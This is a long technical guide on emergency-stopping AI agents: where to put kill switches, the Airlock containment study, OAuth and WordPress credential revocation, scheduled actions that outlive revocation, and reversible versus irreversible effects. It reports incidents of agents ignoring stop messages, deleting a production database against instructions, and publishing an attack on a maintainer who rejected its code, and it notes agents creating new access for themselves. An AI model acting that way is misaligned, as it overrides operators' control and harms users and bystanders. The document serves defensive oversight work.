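| One capability | New calls to that tool | Other routes to the same effect | At the next call | Every task that needs the tool |
| The network | Requests over the blocked route | Work that platforms have already accepted | Once the block is in force | Anything else on that route, including status checks |
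| The platform's own block | New requests from the agent's account | The agent's work elsewhere; possibly queued and scheduled items | At the next request after the block | The work of anyone who shares the account |
| The model provider | New output from the model | Calls the harness has already received; agents using another provider | At the next request to the model | Every service on the same provider account |

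For most operators, the harness is the best place to put the first emergency stop. A stop there doesn't depend on the model following instructions or on another company, and the operator can often limit it to one run or one tool. But it may fail if the harness itself has gone wrong, so the operator also needs a stop, on the network or at the platform, that the harness can't bypass.

A network block works even if a tool ignores the harness, but it can make it harder to tell what happened. Cutting the connection cancels any MCP request still waiting for a reply, so an edit in progress could become another edit whose outcome is unknown. If the publisher's checking program uses the same route, it can no longer read article 121 either. Someone needs a separate way to log in.

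The August 2026 advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. SC Media UK reports two further recommendations: networks should refuse every connection that isn't on an approved list, and each agent should have its own identity with short-lived credentials. The publisher could then cut its agent off from the site by removing one entry from the list, and the platform could block the agent's separate account without locking out a human editor.

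The NCSC also recommends that named people or groups be responsible for an agent's activity, and that agents always run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can communicate with. DIGIT considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust option for particularly risky work. That would suit an agent that analyses files, but not one that corrects articles on a hosted site, because it has to connect to the site.

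Stopping an agent at the model provider disrupts more other work than stopping it anywhere else. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. Even the publisher's customer-support chat might stop if it used the same account. In the article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises dividing agents into small groups and giving each agent workload its own identity, so that an operator can limit one without disturbing the rest. Gulf News notes that a provider's controls don't automatically cover copies of a model that other organisations run independently.

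When the operator knows which action is the problem, disabling only that capability does the least damage. If the corrections had been fine and only the newsletter had been a mistake, the publisher could have disconnected the mailing service from the site and let the agent continue. That would have prevented further newsletters, but it would not have stopped the 12,000 copies already with the mailing service.

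### A stop sent as a message

Typing "stop" is the most natural way to try to halt an agent, but it is also the least dependable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between people and AI systems broke down. In one incident from 2026, a Meta director who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was using OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent, when she saw her agent begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

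It is unclear from the account why the commands failed, but such messages can fail in at least two ways. The harness may hold a message until the current tool calls finish, or the model may receive it and keep requesting deletions. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded.

Instructions given in advance can fail too. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's production database, although the founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues argue that a model weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, whereas a real boundary would hold regardless of the model's output. An operator should therefore build the stop command into the harness. If someone sends "stop" from a phone, the harness should detect the word and block further tool calls before informing the model.

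In 42 of the 695 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. In 60 incidents in another category, people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody can reach a stop button that quickly, so protection against such an action must be in place before the run starts.

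These counts don't show how common either failure is, because the study draws on two public databases that may over-represent severe cases. In the cases described, people who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, through a second device or an administrator. In one case, neighbours called the police, who entered a flat and unplugged a smart speaker that was playing loud music at 2 am.

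### A bot that was too costly to switch off

Wang and colleagues also include an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending technicians to customers by mistake, despite staff attempts to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), a fuller account from someone who says they saw the events closely, suggests that the difficulty in stopping the bot was not purely technical.

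The company introduced the bot in early 2018, long before today's agents. It followed fixed rules and intercepted every network incident. It first tried to repair the fault remotely. If that failed, it assumed the customer needed a visit and sent a technician. It passed a case to a human operator only when neither option seemed to apply. Some faults required a person to connect several clues, and for those the bot ordered expensive visits that a human would have avoided.

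The company had placed the bot between its customers and its human operators, so it couldn't switch the bot off for only some incidents. Switching it off entirely would have meant handling every incident manually, but the company had already let go of the staff who could do that. It kept the bot running while a repair project went on for more than a year, at an alleged cost of about $11 million.

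The account doesn't name the company or any documents, so its figures are uncertain, but its explanation is plausible. To solve the problem it describes, the company needed a way to disable one capability, not a faster off switch. If the bot had kept doing remote repairs but passed every proposed visit to a person, the remaining staff would have had fewer cases to handle and the unnecessary visits could have stopped.

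The publisher can stop its agent more easily because the 149 articles can keep the old product name for another day. An operator whose agent answers urgent customer requests needs people ready to take over before it stops the agent.

### Agents on other people's platforms

The people an agent affects often have no way to disable it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built on OpenClaw that submitted code to a software project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code because AI had generated it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Rejecting the code gave him no control over what the agent published.

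A platform can block an account, but it first has to recognise that the account is causing a problem. A bot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, posted hundreds of comments answering questions on Reddit over about a week, some of them about suicide. Readers took it for a person until an engineer identified it. People who encounter an agent in public need to know that it is an agent and whom to contact about it. Operators can put this information in the account's profile, including an address that someone monitors whenever the agent is running.

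A block by the platform also applies only to that platform. If the publisher's site blocked the agent's account, the agent could still use any other service it had access to. An operator therefore can't rely on whichever platform first receives a complaint to stop the agent.

### Stopping the source, the team or only the affected work

Agents often work from one another's output. Suppose the publisher had a second agent that wrote social media posts from the corrected articles. Disabling the first agent would prevent new corrections, but the second could still publish posts based on errors the first had already introduced. Disabling both would also stop posts about unrelated articles.

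Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to stop only the work that a faulty output has affected. Agents must send their messages and external actions through a control program on each machine. The program records what each agent has read. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses these records to trace which agents and pending actions the output has affected.

It can then apply either a full quarantine or an optimised cut. Full quarantine pauses all the affected work and blocks its external actions. The optimised cut looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps the affected work from causing protected effects, such as switching a device. For example, it may remove an agent's permission to use a lamp but let the agent keep answering questions.

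A late block is useless, so the optimised cut compares each block's estimated delay, 450 milliseconds by default, with the time left before the action could commit. The publisher's cancellation request also had to arrive in time. Airlock waits for the machines to confirm that the blocks are in force, rather than relying on the delay estimate, before it declares the fault contained and releases temporary holds it no longer needs.

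One test used a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a schedule for the devices when the service started. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and operated a desk lamp. A third agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule. The researchers put an error in the schedule, and the assistant kept the error in its memory from one answer to the next.

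In the harder version of the test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, it had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands. If nobody intervened, 13 more would follow, the first of them 7.6 seconds later. Zhan and colleagues report that, when the alert fired, agents had issued only one of 76 harmful effects that a stop could still prevent. Deleting queued commands would therefore have helped very little, because nearly all the preventable harm would come from work that hadn't run yet.

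By 10:00, however, the publisher's agent has already handed over 30 edits, two posts and a newsletter. An operator needs to deal with both the work already handed over and the work that hasn't been, and how much there is of each depends on how the job is built.

The researchers compared several stops, with these average results after the late alert:

| What the operator stops | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected agent |
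|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| The faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All commands to devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| All affected work (full quarantine) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The assistant's lamp permission (optimised cut) | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source did nothing here because the assistant had already read the schedule. When the alert came before the assistant read it, blocking the source was the best choice, with no wrong lamp commands and all 45 answers correct. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy third agent.

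Stopping the planner's team did exactly as well as full quarantine after the late alert, so this test alone doesn't justify tracing what each agent has read. The stronger evidence comes from a separate set of 54 runs, in which ordinary programs stood in for seven agents working on shared tasks:

| What the operator stops | Runs with no harmful effect after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
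|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Every task downstream of the fault | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| All protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| All affected work (full quarantine) | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Selected actions and permissions (optimised cut) | 54 of 54 | 100% |

In these runs, the faulty output often crossed from one team to another, so stopping one team left harmful work running elsewhere. Stopping everything downstream was safe but wasted most of the healthy work.

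The controls built into existing agent software had the same weaknesses. Cancelling the faulty agent through A2A prevented all later harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the healthy work that was at risk. LangGraph can also restart from a state saved before the fault, but in the tests this repeated 25 external actions. If the publisher's run included sending a newsletter, such a restart could send it twice.

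Zhan and colleagues also tested Airlock with real language models that prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. Whenever they corrupted a booking, the model that read it acted on the false information. With Airlock, no wrong lamp command or room announcement took effect after the alert. When the fault began with the main planner, full quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

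### What Airlock's results leave out

Airlock's guarantee covers faults, including agents misled by malicious text, but not agents that adapt their behaviour to get around the controls. It also requires all messages and external actions to pass through the control programs, a condition that also limits Khan's gate. If the publisher's two agents could exchange text through a folder that Airlock doesn't monitor, Airlock might miss the connection between them.

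Containing a fault also requires identifying its source correctly. Most of the comparisons gave Airlock an alert that named the true source. In a smaller test, the alert named only a later symptom, and Airlock started from the first candidate on its list. In all 36 runs, the first candidate was the symptom and the second was the true source. In the nine runs where the source had also fed other branches of the work, starting from the symptom never contained the fault.

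Tracing can also stop too much, because the records show what an agent received but not whether that input influenced the result. In a trial with three coding agents, three stale texts led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as affected. Airlock also flagged an agent that had read a faulty document to repair it, because the system had no way to declare the repaired version clean.

The Airlock prototype worked well with about ten agents on three machines. With 63 agents, its central program fell behind, and records arrived up to nearly two minutes late. Only one of 22 runs avoided harmful effects after the alert. Airlock correctly reported that it could not confirm containment, and it didn't release any holds early, but it could not block actions it had no record of.

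These results come from Airlock's own developers, who published the code and reported several predictions that failed. That makes the study more credible, but other teams have yet to show that the advantage holds on ordinary business systems. For a publisher with one agent and a few tools, a stop in the harness and a separate account on the platform would be much simpler. Airlock's approach becomes attractive when many agents share data and stopping all of them would be disruptive.

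### Denying actions or holding them for later

Once an emergency disable is on, the software can deny each new action the agent requests or hold it until a person decides. The agent would have to request a denied action again later.

The WordPress plugin described in *Agentic Daisy AI Agent Firewall* has an emergency stop button at the top of every one of its screens. While the stop is on, the plugin refuses every agent action, including reads, and records each refusal. Actions already waiting for approval remain in the queue. The developer chose to deny new actions rather than queue them so that a runaway agent couldn't flood the approval queue while people were investigating.

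That is the right choice for the publisher. Holding the remaining corrections would add as many as 149 entries to a queue that somebody might be searching for the one action that matters. The corrections are also suspect, so the publisher would probably have to refuse them all. Even correct edits could go stale while they waited, as approvals do.

Holding makes more sense when the agent is healthy and the interruption has another cause. If the publisher stopped all agents because the mailing service was faulty, the article corrections could wait and then continue. Airlock uses both reversible holds and permanent revocations, and the optimised cut can release healthy work once it has confirmed that the fault is contained.

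A denial should include a next step for the agent, since an agent that receives only an error may retry or look for another route. The plugin returns a reason, such as "lockdown", and indicates whether retrying could help. This may reduce pointless requests from an agent that is working properly, but the block must still work if the agent ignores the response.

Refusing reads keeps an agent from collecting more unpublished text during an incident, but it also prevents the agent from checking which of its edits took effect. A person, or a program with its own login, has to check instead.

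The plugin's documentation helps to identify gaps in its emergency stop. The stop doesn't control commands that someone runs directly on the server, or programs that write straight to the database. By default, the plugin also allows changes from programs that log in with an application password no agent has claimed, and only records those changes as "untracked". Because the stop covers agents, it may miss these programs. An operator who wants it to stop all automation should first check which legitimate programs use unclaimed passwords, then turn on the setting that refuses them.

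### Testing a stop before it is needed

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. The article argues that organisations should also test agents working as a team, and shouldn't give them access to systems until they pass. The access check matters more, because an agent may report that it has stopped while its tools are still running.

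The publisher could run such a drill on a copy of its site, with a test mailing list that contains only staff addresses:

1. Start a run with 20 corrections, a scheduled post and a newsletter, along with a second agent that uses the corrected articles.
2. Without warning, ask the person on duty to stop it halfway through, using only the device they would have with them at a weekend.
3. Record when they pressed stop and when the last change reached the site or the mailing service.
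4. Restart the harness and wait past the next scheduled run, to see whether any work resumes.
5. Repeat the drill with the harness's stop button disabled, so that the person has to use the network or the platform.
6. Try to read and edit an article with the agent's login, to find out whether it still works.

The publisher should take the results from the site's edit history and the mailing service's records. Zhan and colleagues similarly scored their tests from independent records at the destination instead of Airlock's own logs.

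A drill should also involve as many agents as will run together in practice. Zhan and colleagues predicted from a simulation that Airlock would prevent all harm after the alert with 63 agents spread over 32 simulated sites. When they ran that setup on real computers, Airlock did not prevent all the harm in any of ten runs. The prediction was wrong because the simulation assumed that records would arrive instantly.

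The time limit for a successful drill depends on what the agent can do. Gulf News describes a rule at OpenAI that, for its most severe alerts, the company should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is sensible because nobody has to prove first that something is wrong. But if the publisher's mailing service sends ten copies a second, the remaining 12,000 newsletters would go out in 20 minutes. The publisher would need either a much shorter limit or a rule that holds every newsletter for approval.

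The drill should continue after the agent stops. Under earlier NCSC guidance, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, teams should decide before deployment who can stop an agent. That person also needs to know what happens to the work. The publisher should leave the agent off for a morning while staff make urgent corrections by hand, to find out before an emergency whether they can keep up.

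## Revoking delegated access

The agent's login to the site still works after the publisher has stopped the agent. A tool still running on a separate thread could use it, and so could a second agent that got its access from the first. Revocation prevents this by withdrawing a grant or credential before it expires. The platform or the credential's issuer enforces it, so it works even if the operator's own software has gone wrong. But revocation can take from a moment to an hour or more, and it doesn't stop actions that don't need the agent's credential.

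### From a person to an agent to a second agent

In delegation, one party grants part of its authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on to another agent. The publisher's managing editor let the correction agent read, edit and publish posts. Suppose this agent also found the old product name in photo captions and handed the captions to a second agent, the caption agent. An administrator had earlier given the caption agent its own grant to read and edit posts and upload images.

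Zhan and colleagues state the rule that their Airlock system applies to such handovers. The rights of the child (the agent that receives the task) must lie within both its own grant and the rights of the parent (the agent that hands the task over):

rights(child) ⊆ grant(child) ∩ rights(parent)

| Right | Correction agent (parent) | Caption agent's own grant | Caption agent in this task |
|---|---|---|---|
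| Read posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish or schedule posts | Yes | No | No |
| Upload images | No | Yes | No |

Without the limit to the parent's rights, the correction agent could ask the caption agent to upload images, which the correction agent isn't allowed to do itself. The limit to the child's own grant stops the correction agent from making the caption agent publish.

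The rule limits each agent but not their combined actions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, each agent must reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it. The software has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step, or two agents could reserve the same last item. An operator who allows one newsletter per run needs a record like this as soon as more than one agent can send it.

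The rule also has to hold over time. If the publisher revokes the correction agent's access at 10:00, the caption agent should lose its rights in this task too, because its parent has none left. Whether it does depends on how the platform identifies the two agents and checks their credentials.

### Borrowed logins and separate identities

Many platforms use OAuth, a set of standards that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. An issuer, called the authorization server in OAuth, gives the application a token, and the platform accepts the token with each request. The issuer and the platform may belong to the same company.

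*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for somebody. With impersonation, the agent receives some or all of the person's rights, and the platform can't tell it from the person. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the person and the agent.

An operator can set up an agent's access to a website in three ways:

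| Arrangement | Name on the agent's edits | Can the operator cut off the agent alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the managing editor's password | The managing editor's | No, she needs a new password too |
| The agent has its own credential for her account | The managing editor's | Yes, by revoking that credential, but blocking the account locks her out |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's | Yes, by revoking the credential or blocking the account |

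The publisher's agent has its own Editor account, so the managing editor can still log in and deal with the scheduled posts after the publisher blocks the agent.

The easiest setup methods don't always give an agent a separate account. According to the WordPress Plugin Directory, the simplest way to connect an agent through Agent Abilities for MCP is to approve it in the browser over OAuth, after which "the agent acts as your own account". The plugin's other method creates a dedicated user with few rights and gives the agent a password for it. An operator who wants both a separate identity and the OAuth token's narrower access might log in as the dedicated user before approving the connection, but should check which name then appears on the agent's edits.

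A token that names both the user and the agent allows more precise revocation. *OAuth Actor Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, gives the example of a travel assistant that acts for a user called Alice. The token lists Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor, and labels the assistant as an AI agent. If Alice withdraws her permission, the issuer should refuse new tokens for that pair. Alice can still log in herself, and the assistant can still work for other people.

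This works only if each agent has its own entry. A company that runs many agents may register them all as one OAuth application, and McGuinness points out that the application's name then doesn't identify which agent made a request. An operator who revoked that application's access would cut off every agent registered under it.

### How a revocation reaches the platform

The simplest case is a password that the platform issues to one application. WordPress' *Application Passwords* describes such passwords as tied to one user account, shown only once and separately revocable. To cut off the agent, someone opens the account's profile page, finds the password by name and revokes it. The code in WordPress' *wp_validate_application_password* checks the password that arrives with a request, so the agent's next request should fail. Changing the account's main password may not cut off the agent,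 because the two passwords are separate.

OAuth usually involves two tokens. The access token goes to the platform with each request and typically expires soon. The refresh token goes only to the issuer, and the client (the software that uses the tokens, here the harness) exchanges it for a new access token when the old one runs out. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, require issuers that follow the standard to support the revocation of refresh tokens and recommend it for access tokens. A revocation then goes through these steps:

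1. The client sends the refresh token to the issuer's revocation address, together with its own credentials.
2. The issuer checks the client's identity and confirms that it issued the token to this client.
3. The issuer invalidates the refresh token. Some of its servers may learn of this later than others.
4. If the issuer can revoke access tokens, it should also invalidate every access token based on the same grant.
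5. The platform refuses the access token when it next checks with the issuer, or when the token expires if it never checks.

An operator who revokes only the access token may achieve little, because a harness that is still running could use the refresh token to get a new one. The issuer may revoke the refresh token as well, but doesn't have to.

The issuer's reply can also mislead. The issuer reports success even if the token was already invalid, because the request's purpose has been achieved. An operator who pastes in the wrong token therefore gets the same reply as one who has cut off the agent. If the issuer replies that its service is unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists.

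The last step depends on how the platform checks access tokens. A self-contained token carries all the information the platform needs to verify it without contacting the issuer. Another kind of token only refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the platform has to look it up, and the lookup shows whether the token has been revoked. For a self-contained token, the issuer needs a separate way to notify the platform of a revocation, which Lodderstedt and colleagues did not standardise.

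Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardised the lookup. The platform sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is active. A platform can look up self-contained tokens too. It may cache the answer to reduce traffic, but Richer warns that a revoked token may then still work until the cached answer expires. Platforms that handle sensitive operations can turn caching off. The issuer should not say why a token is inactive, so the operator can't tell from a refusal whether the token was revoked or had expired.

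| Credential | Expires by itself? | How it is checked | When revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress application password | No | The site checks its own records when a request arrives | At the next request |
| Self-contained access token, no lookup | Yes | The platform reads the token itself | Only when the token expires, unless the issuer notifies the platform |
| Looked-up access token | Yes | The platform asks the issuer or reuses a recent answer | At the next lookup |
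| Refresh token | Depends on the issuer | The issuer checks it when the client asks for a new access token | At the next attempt to renew |

### How long the platform can accept new actions

An operator can calculate a limit on the delay. Let *d* be the propagation delay, the time until the revocation has reached every server that issues or looks up tokens. For each credential *i* that still works at that moment, let *r*ᵢ be its remaining lifetime and *c*ᵢ the longest possible time until the platform's next check with the issuer. The platform can accept new actions for at most this long after the operator revokes access:

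*W* = *d* + maxᵢ min(*r*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

The formula takes the shorter of the two times for each credential because either an expiry or a check ends its use. It then takes the longest result because the agent needs only one working credential.

Suppose the issuer gave the publisher's agent a 60-minute access token at 09:50, and the publisher revokes all of the agent's access at 10:00. The token has 50 minutes left. Assume for now that the revocation reaches every server immediately, so *d* is zero.

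| How the platform checks the token | Calculation | Last moment for a new edit |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | min(50 minutes, no check) = 50 minutes | 10:50 |
| Lookup, with answers cached for 60 seconds | min(50 minutes, 60 seconds) = 60 seconds | 10:01 |
| Lookup for every request | min(50 minutes, 0) = 0 | 10:00 |

The agent had sent 151 edits in the 75 minutes since the managing editor approved the job, or about two a minute. If the harness kept running, the agent could change roughly 100 more articles before 10:50, but only about two before 10:01. When a service accepts a self-contained token without a lookup, revocation is far too slow to be the first emergency stop.

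A propagation delay of two seconds would move the limit for the cached lookup to 10:01:02. Without a lookup, the existing token would still expire at 10:50, but a server that had not yet received the revocation could accept the refresh token at 10:00:01 and issue a new 60-minute token, which would work until 11:00:01. The formula includes such tokens because it covers the credentials that still work at the end of the propagation delay.

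These delays can vary a lot within one system. In pilot runs of Airlock, 99% of control commands took effect within about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, depending on the machine. In the main tests, the busiest machine took 2.3 seconds to reach 99%, so operators should measure the delay under heavy load.

Application passwords have no expiry date, which the WordPress user senna765 complains about in the feature request *Invalidate application password*. But by the formula, revoking one should work almost at once because the site checks it against its own records, whereas a self-contained token could keep working for another 50 minutes. If nobody remembers to revoke the password, it works indefinitely. Application passwords therefore suit operators who keep a good list of credentials, while short-lived tokens offer more protection to those who don't.

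Operators usually can't set these values, but they can find them out. The issuer's response should include the token's lifetime in seconds. The platform's caching time is harder to find, but an operator can estimate it by revoking a test credential and then repeating a harmless request every few seconds until the platform rejects it.

The limit applies only to new actions. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, so the publisher's 30 queued edits still need a cancellation request.

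### Sub-agents whose tokens outlive the parent's

Suppose the caption agent got its access through a token exchange. At 09:55, it presented the correction agent's token to the issuer and received its own 60-minute token. The publisher revokes the correction agent's token at 10:00, but the caption agent can keep editing until 10:55, five minutes after the correction agent's token would have expired if nobody had revoked it.

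This example complies with the standard. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. An issuer may extend a revocation from one token to the other, but this is "not a general property" of the protocol. The rule about the child token's rights can therefore hold when the issuer creates the token at 09:55 but fail five minutes later.

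A lookup doesn't necessarily help. When the platform asks about the caption agent's token, the issuer may check only that token, which nobody has revoked. The lookup would catch the problem only if the issuer had recorded which parent token the caption agent's token came from and checked the parent too. The correction agent's software can't revoke the caption agent's token either, because an issuer accepts a revocation request only from the client to which it issued the token.

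Refresh tokens can make the problem last much longer. Issuers typically don't provide one when a client exchanges one temporary credential for another, but Jones and colleagues allow it when the client needs access after the original credential has stopped working, for example when the user is offline. A caption agent with a refresh token could renew its access all day unless the issuer checked each time that the original permission still existed.

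McGuinness accepts that revocation can't reach tokens that an issuer has already handed out further down a chain, and calls token lifetime "the primary control". The draft recommends shorter lifetimes for delegated tokens and additional lookups at sensitive platforms. A five-minute token for the caption agent would have expired at 10:00. The drawback is that the agent has to renew its access every few minutes, so it stops working whenever the issuer is unavailable. That seems acceptable for an agent that edits a public website.

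An issuer could also refuse to give a child's token a later expiry time than its parent's. In the example, this would move the limit from 10:55 to 10:50, which helps little unless the parent's token is short-lived too.

Some research systems keep track of the connections that the exchange standard leaves out. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes three of them:

- MiniScope cancels session tokens that depend on a user authorisation once the user has revoked it.
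- SAGA checks whether a token is still valid and limits the number of requests.
- VERA keeps a graph of who delegated authority to whom and can cut a single link. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission still leads to it.

VERA's rule would suit a caption agent that also worked for the publisher's picture desk. Cutting the link from the correction agent would end the captions job but not the agent's work for the picture desk. This is safe only if the platform can identify which job each edit belongs to. Otherwise, the agent could continue the cancelled job using the rights it still has from the picture desk.

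Airlock avoids the problem of surviving tokens by never giving agents tokens. Its control programs recheck an agent's rights at the moment an action commits. A containment command and an action can't run at the same time, so a revocation can't happen between the check and the action. The operator can withdraw one task's right to act on outside systems or revoke a whole credential. This protection doesn't extend outside the system, so if the publisher's agent passed work to an outside firm's agent that held its own tokens, the publisher would have to ask the firm to revoke them.

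### Posts that go live without the agent

The two posts scheduled for 12:00 are a different problem, because publishing them doesn't require any of the agent's credentials. WordPress's code works this way, and the publisher's platform may well too.

When somebody schedules a post, WordPress' *_future_post_hook* function creates a timed job that stores the post's ID and the scheduled time, but no user, token or approval. When the job runs, *check_and_publish_future_post* confirms that the post exists, that its status is still "future" and that its time has arrived, then publishes it. It doesn't check who scheduled the post or whether that account still has access. If the publisher revoked all the agent's tokens and passwords at 10:00, both posts would still go live at noon.

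In the same code, an editor can stop a scheduled post by changing its status to "draft", because the second check then fails and the function does nothing. Moving the date only postpones the post, because the function sets a new timer if it runs too early.

An operator who checks the site shortly after noon may also wrongly conclude that a scheduled post has been stopped. According to a proposal in WordPress's bug tracker, the site runs timed jobs only when it receives traffic, so a post can pass its publication time and still have the status "future". Another ticket quotes the WordPress developer handbook, according to which a waiting job will run no matter how old it is. The person who opened the ticket argues that jobs can be lost. Either way, a post that hasn't appeared by 12:05 could still go live when the next visitor opens a page.

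This design suits human authors. A journalist who schedules a story for the weekend expects it to appear even if her session has expired by then. But the design also means that an agent can leave behind actions that still take effect after its access is revoked.

Zhou and Zhang suggest recording which version of a grant authorised an operation and checking whether anyone has revoked it since. A platform could apply this to scheduled posts by publishing them after an ordinary logout but holding them after an explicit revocation. It would then publish the weekend stories and hold the agent's two posts. On platforms without such a check, an operator can have the harness store the scheduled time and send the publish request at noon. Revoking the agent's access by then would stop the post, but the harness must be running at noon for any post to appear.

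Revoking the agent's login makes no difference to the 12,000 unsent newsletters either, because the platform uses its own key at the mailing service.

An agent may also create new access for itself. Anyone logged in to a WordPress account can add an application password from the account's profile page, and an agent with a signed-in browser could do the same. After revoking the known password, the publisher should check the remaining ones and revoke any that nobody can explain.

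### Revocation across several services

An agent often has accounts with several services, but the OAuth revocation standard covers one token at one issuer. Two approaches aim to notify other services when access is revoked.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool or a company's central login service to ask an issuer, in a single request, to revoke all of a user's tokens. The user then has to log in again before the issuer grants new ones. The operator doesn't need to know which tokens exist, which helps when an agent has obtained some that nobody listed. A security tool would still have to send the request to every issuer involved.

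This makes a separate account for the agent more valuable, because the publisher would want to revoke all of that account's tokens. If the agent used the managing editor's account instead, the same request would also end her own access during the emergency. The request might miss the caption agent's token if that token named a different user or came from another issuer.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has a Shared Signals Framework that lets services send each other signed notices about security events. A companion standard defines a notice that a session has been revoked. The receiving service has to match the notice to the right account and act on it, because the notice doesn't cancel tokens by itself. The propagation delay should include the time this takes. The framework could help a platform that accepts self-contained tokens, since the platform would learn of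 a revocation without a lookup on every request.

Neither approach would have stopped the publisher's scheduled posts, which don't depend on a token or a session. Parecki's and McGuinness's proposals are also still drafts. Parecki's February version was set to expire on 29 August 2026, and McGuinness's April version on 1 November. Zhou and Zhang list coordinating pending actions across services as an open problem, partly because services differ in whether they can cancel work, detect duplicates or report outcomes. An operator should therefore keep its own list of every account and issuer its agents use, and assume it will have to revoke access at each one separately.

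### The order in which to revoke

Revoking an agent's login too early can make it harder to cancel work the agent has already started. An A2A server shows a task only to callers authorized to see it, and some platforms may accept a cancellation only from the account that started the work. If the publisher revoked the login first, it could lose its only way to cancel the 30 queued edits. Once the harness has stopped sending new actions, the publisher should send the cancellation requests and then revoke the login. If the harness can't be stopped, the publisher has to revoke the login first, because new edits will do more damage than the queued ones.

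The publisher should then revoke the refresh token before the access token, so that no software can renew its access in between. It should revoke any sub-agents' tokens next. Meanwhile, the managing editor can use her own login to set the two scheduled posts back to drafts.

After revoking access, someone should test whether the revocation worked. A user reported in WordPress's bug tracker that revoking an application password returned a success message but left the password in place. The fault is probably rare, because a tester couldn't reproduce it on a clean installation and the user had been running a plugin that blocks application passwords. But it takes little effort to wait until the calculated limit has passed and then try the old credential on a test post.

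The "last used" column on the profile page can't replace that test. According to WordPress' *Application Passwords*, an integration guide with the same title as the manual page, the site doesn't update the column with every use, so it is accurate only to within 24 hours. If the agent used its password at 08:45 and again at 10:20, the column could still show 08:45.

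## When a running action cannot be cancelled

Stopping the agent and revoking its login won't restore the 120 articles it has already changed, and the 30 queued edits may still go ahead. Suppose the platform doesn't let customers remove queued edits, and the agent replaced the outdated product name with the name of another product the publisher also writes about. For each effect, the publisher has to work out whether it can restore the earlier state, make up for the damage, or do neither.

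### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sorts actions into three classes. A reversible action leaves no effect once undone, as when a user clears a draft text field. A compensable action has a lasting effect that nobody can withdraw, but a second action, called compensation, can offset it, as when a cancellation message follows a mistaken notification. An irreversible action permanently changes another system, for example by completing a financial settlement.

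Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The operator can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to an unpublished draft can meet all three, but the agent's edits to live articles fail the last one because readers may have seen the wrong name. The publisher can restore the text, but the most it can do for those readers is publish a correction.

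| Effect | Class | What the operator can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to an unpublished draft | Reversible | Restore the saved text | Nothing |
| Post scheduled for noon | Reversible until noon | Set it back to a draft | Nothing |
| Edit to a live article | Compensable | Restore the text and add a correction | What readers remember; copies elsewhere |
| New post, live for an hour | Compensable | Correct it or take it down | Copies in feeds, caches and other sites |
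| Email with a wrong product name | Compensable | Send a correction | Some people read only the first email |
| Email with confidential text | Irreversible | Ask recipients not to pass it on | The recipients know the contents |

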